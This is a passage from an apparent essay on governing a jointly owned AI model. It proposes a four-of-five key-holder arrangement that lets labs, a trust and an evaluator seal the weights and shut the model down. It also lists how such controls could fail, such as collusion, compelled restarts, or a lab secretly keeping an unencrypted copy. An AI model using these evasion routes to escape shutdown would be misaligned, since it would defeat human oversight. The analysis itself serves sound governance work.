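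*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a broader case for collective control, arguing that publishing weights still gives the public no say over the data and computing behind a model. This may justify involving more people in building a model, but it does not settle how many of them should have to agree to shut it down. Forethought's nine countries could stop their model more easily than critics could stop a model with a single owner, whereas Long's network could keep running against the wishes of most of its owners.

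### A combined arrangement for labs A and B

Suppose A and B had agreed on these terms before training their model:

1. W owns the weights, and the labs receive 60% and 40% of its income. A purpose trust holds a special share with a veto over borrowing, selling the weights and changing W's rules.
2. W licenses each lab to run the model only while no safety warning is in force.
3. The weights stay encrypted outside protected chips, which need daily approval from four of five key-holders: A, B, W's independent manager, the trust and an outside evaluator.
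4. L takes A's interest in W as collateral and consents to safety shutdowns. C uses the model through a lab's servers and has a right to move to another model.

When A discovers the dangerous capability, it and the evaluator withhold their approval, and the model stops within a day, including in B's data centre. B cannot restart it, because that takes four key shares and only three remain. If B goes bankrupt, its trustee gets B's income, key share and limited licence, but cannot gather four shares. If A goes bankrupt and its trustee wants to run the model, the evaluator and the trust can keep it off without A. L can sell A's interest in W, but the buyer cannot restart the model alone.

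A gets the weights sealed quickly but may not get them deleted. B would probably insist on terms that forbid holders from destroying their key shares and require the trust's approval before anyone deletes the encrypted file. A might accept this, because a thief would need the file and four key shares, or a way to break the protected chips.

The arrangement can still fail if four holders agree to run a dangerous model for the money, or if two stop a safe one to hurt a competitor. The second risk would be lower if both labs split the evaluator's fees equally, and if there were compensation for false warnings. A government with authority over four of the holders might compel them to run the model. The labs could give some shares to people abroad, but those people might face orders from their own governments.

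The labs would also have to make these arrangements early. Here, A, B and the escrow agent already have copies of the weights, so B could sign every document, hand over an encrypted file and secretly keep an unencrypted copy, and no audit could prove that it hadn't. B also has little reason to sign once A has announced that it wants the model deleted. Before training, neither lab knows which of them will want to stop the model, so both have more reason to accept a rule that lets others stop it.
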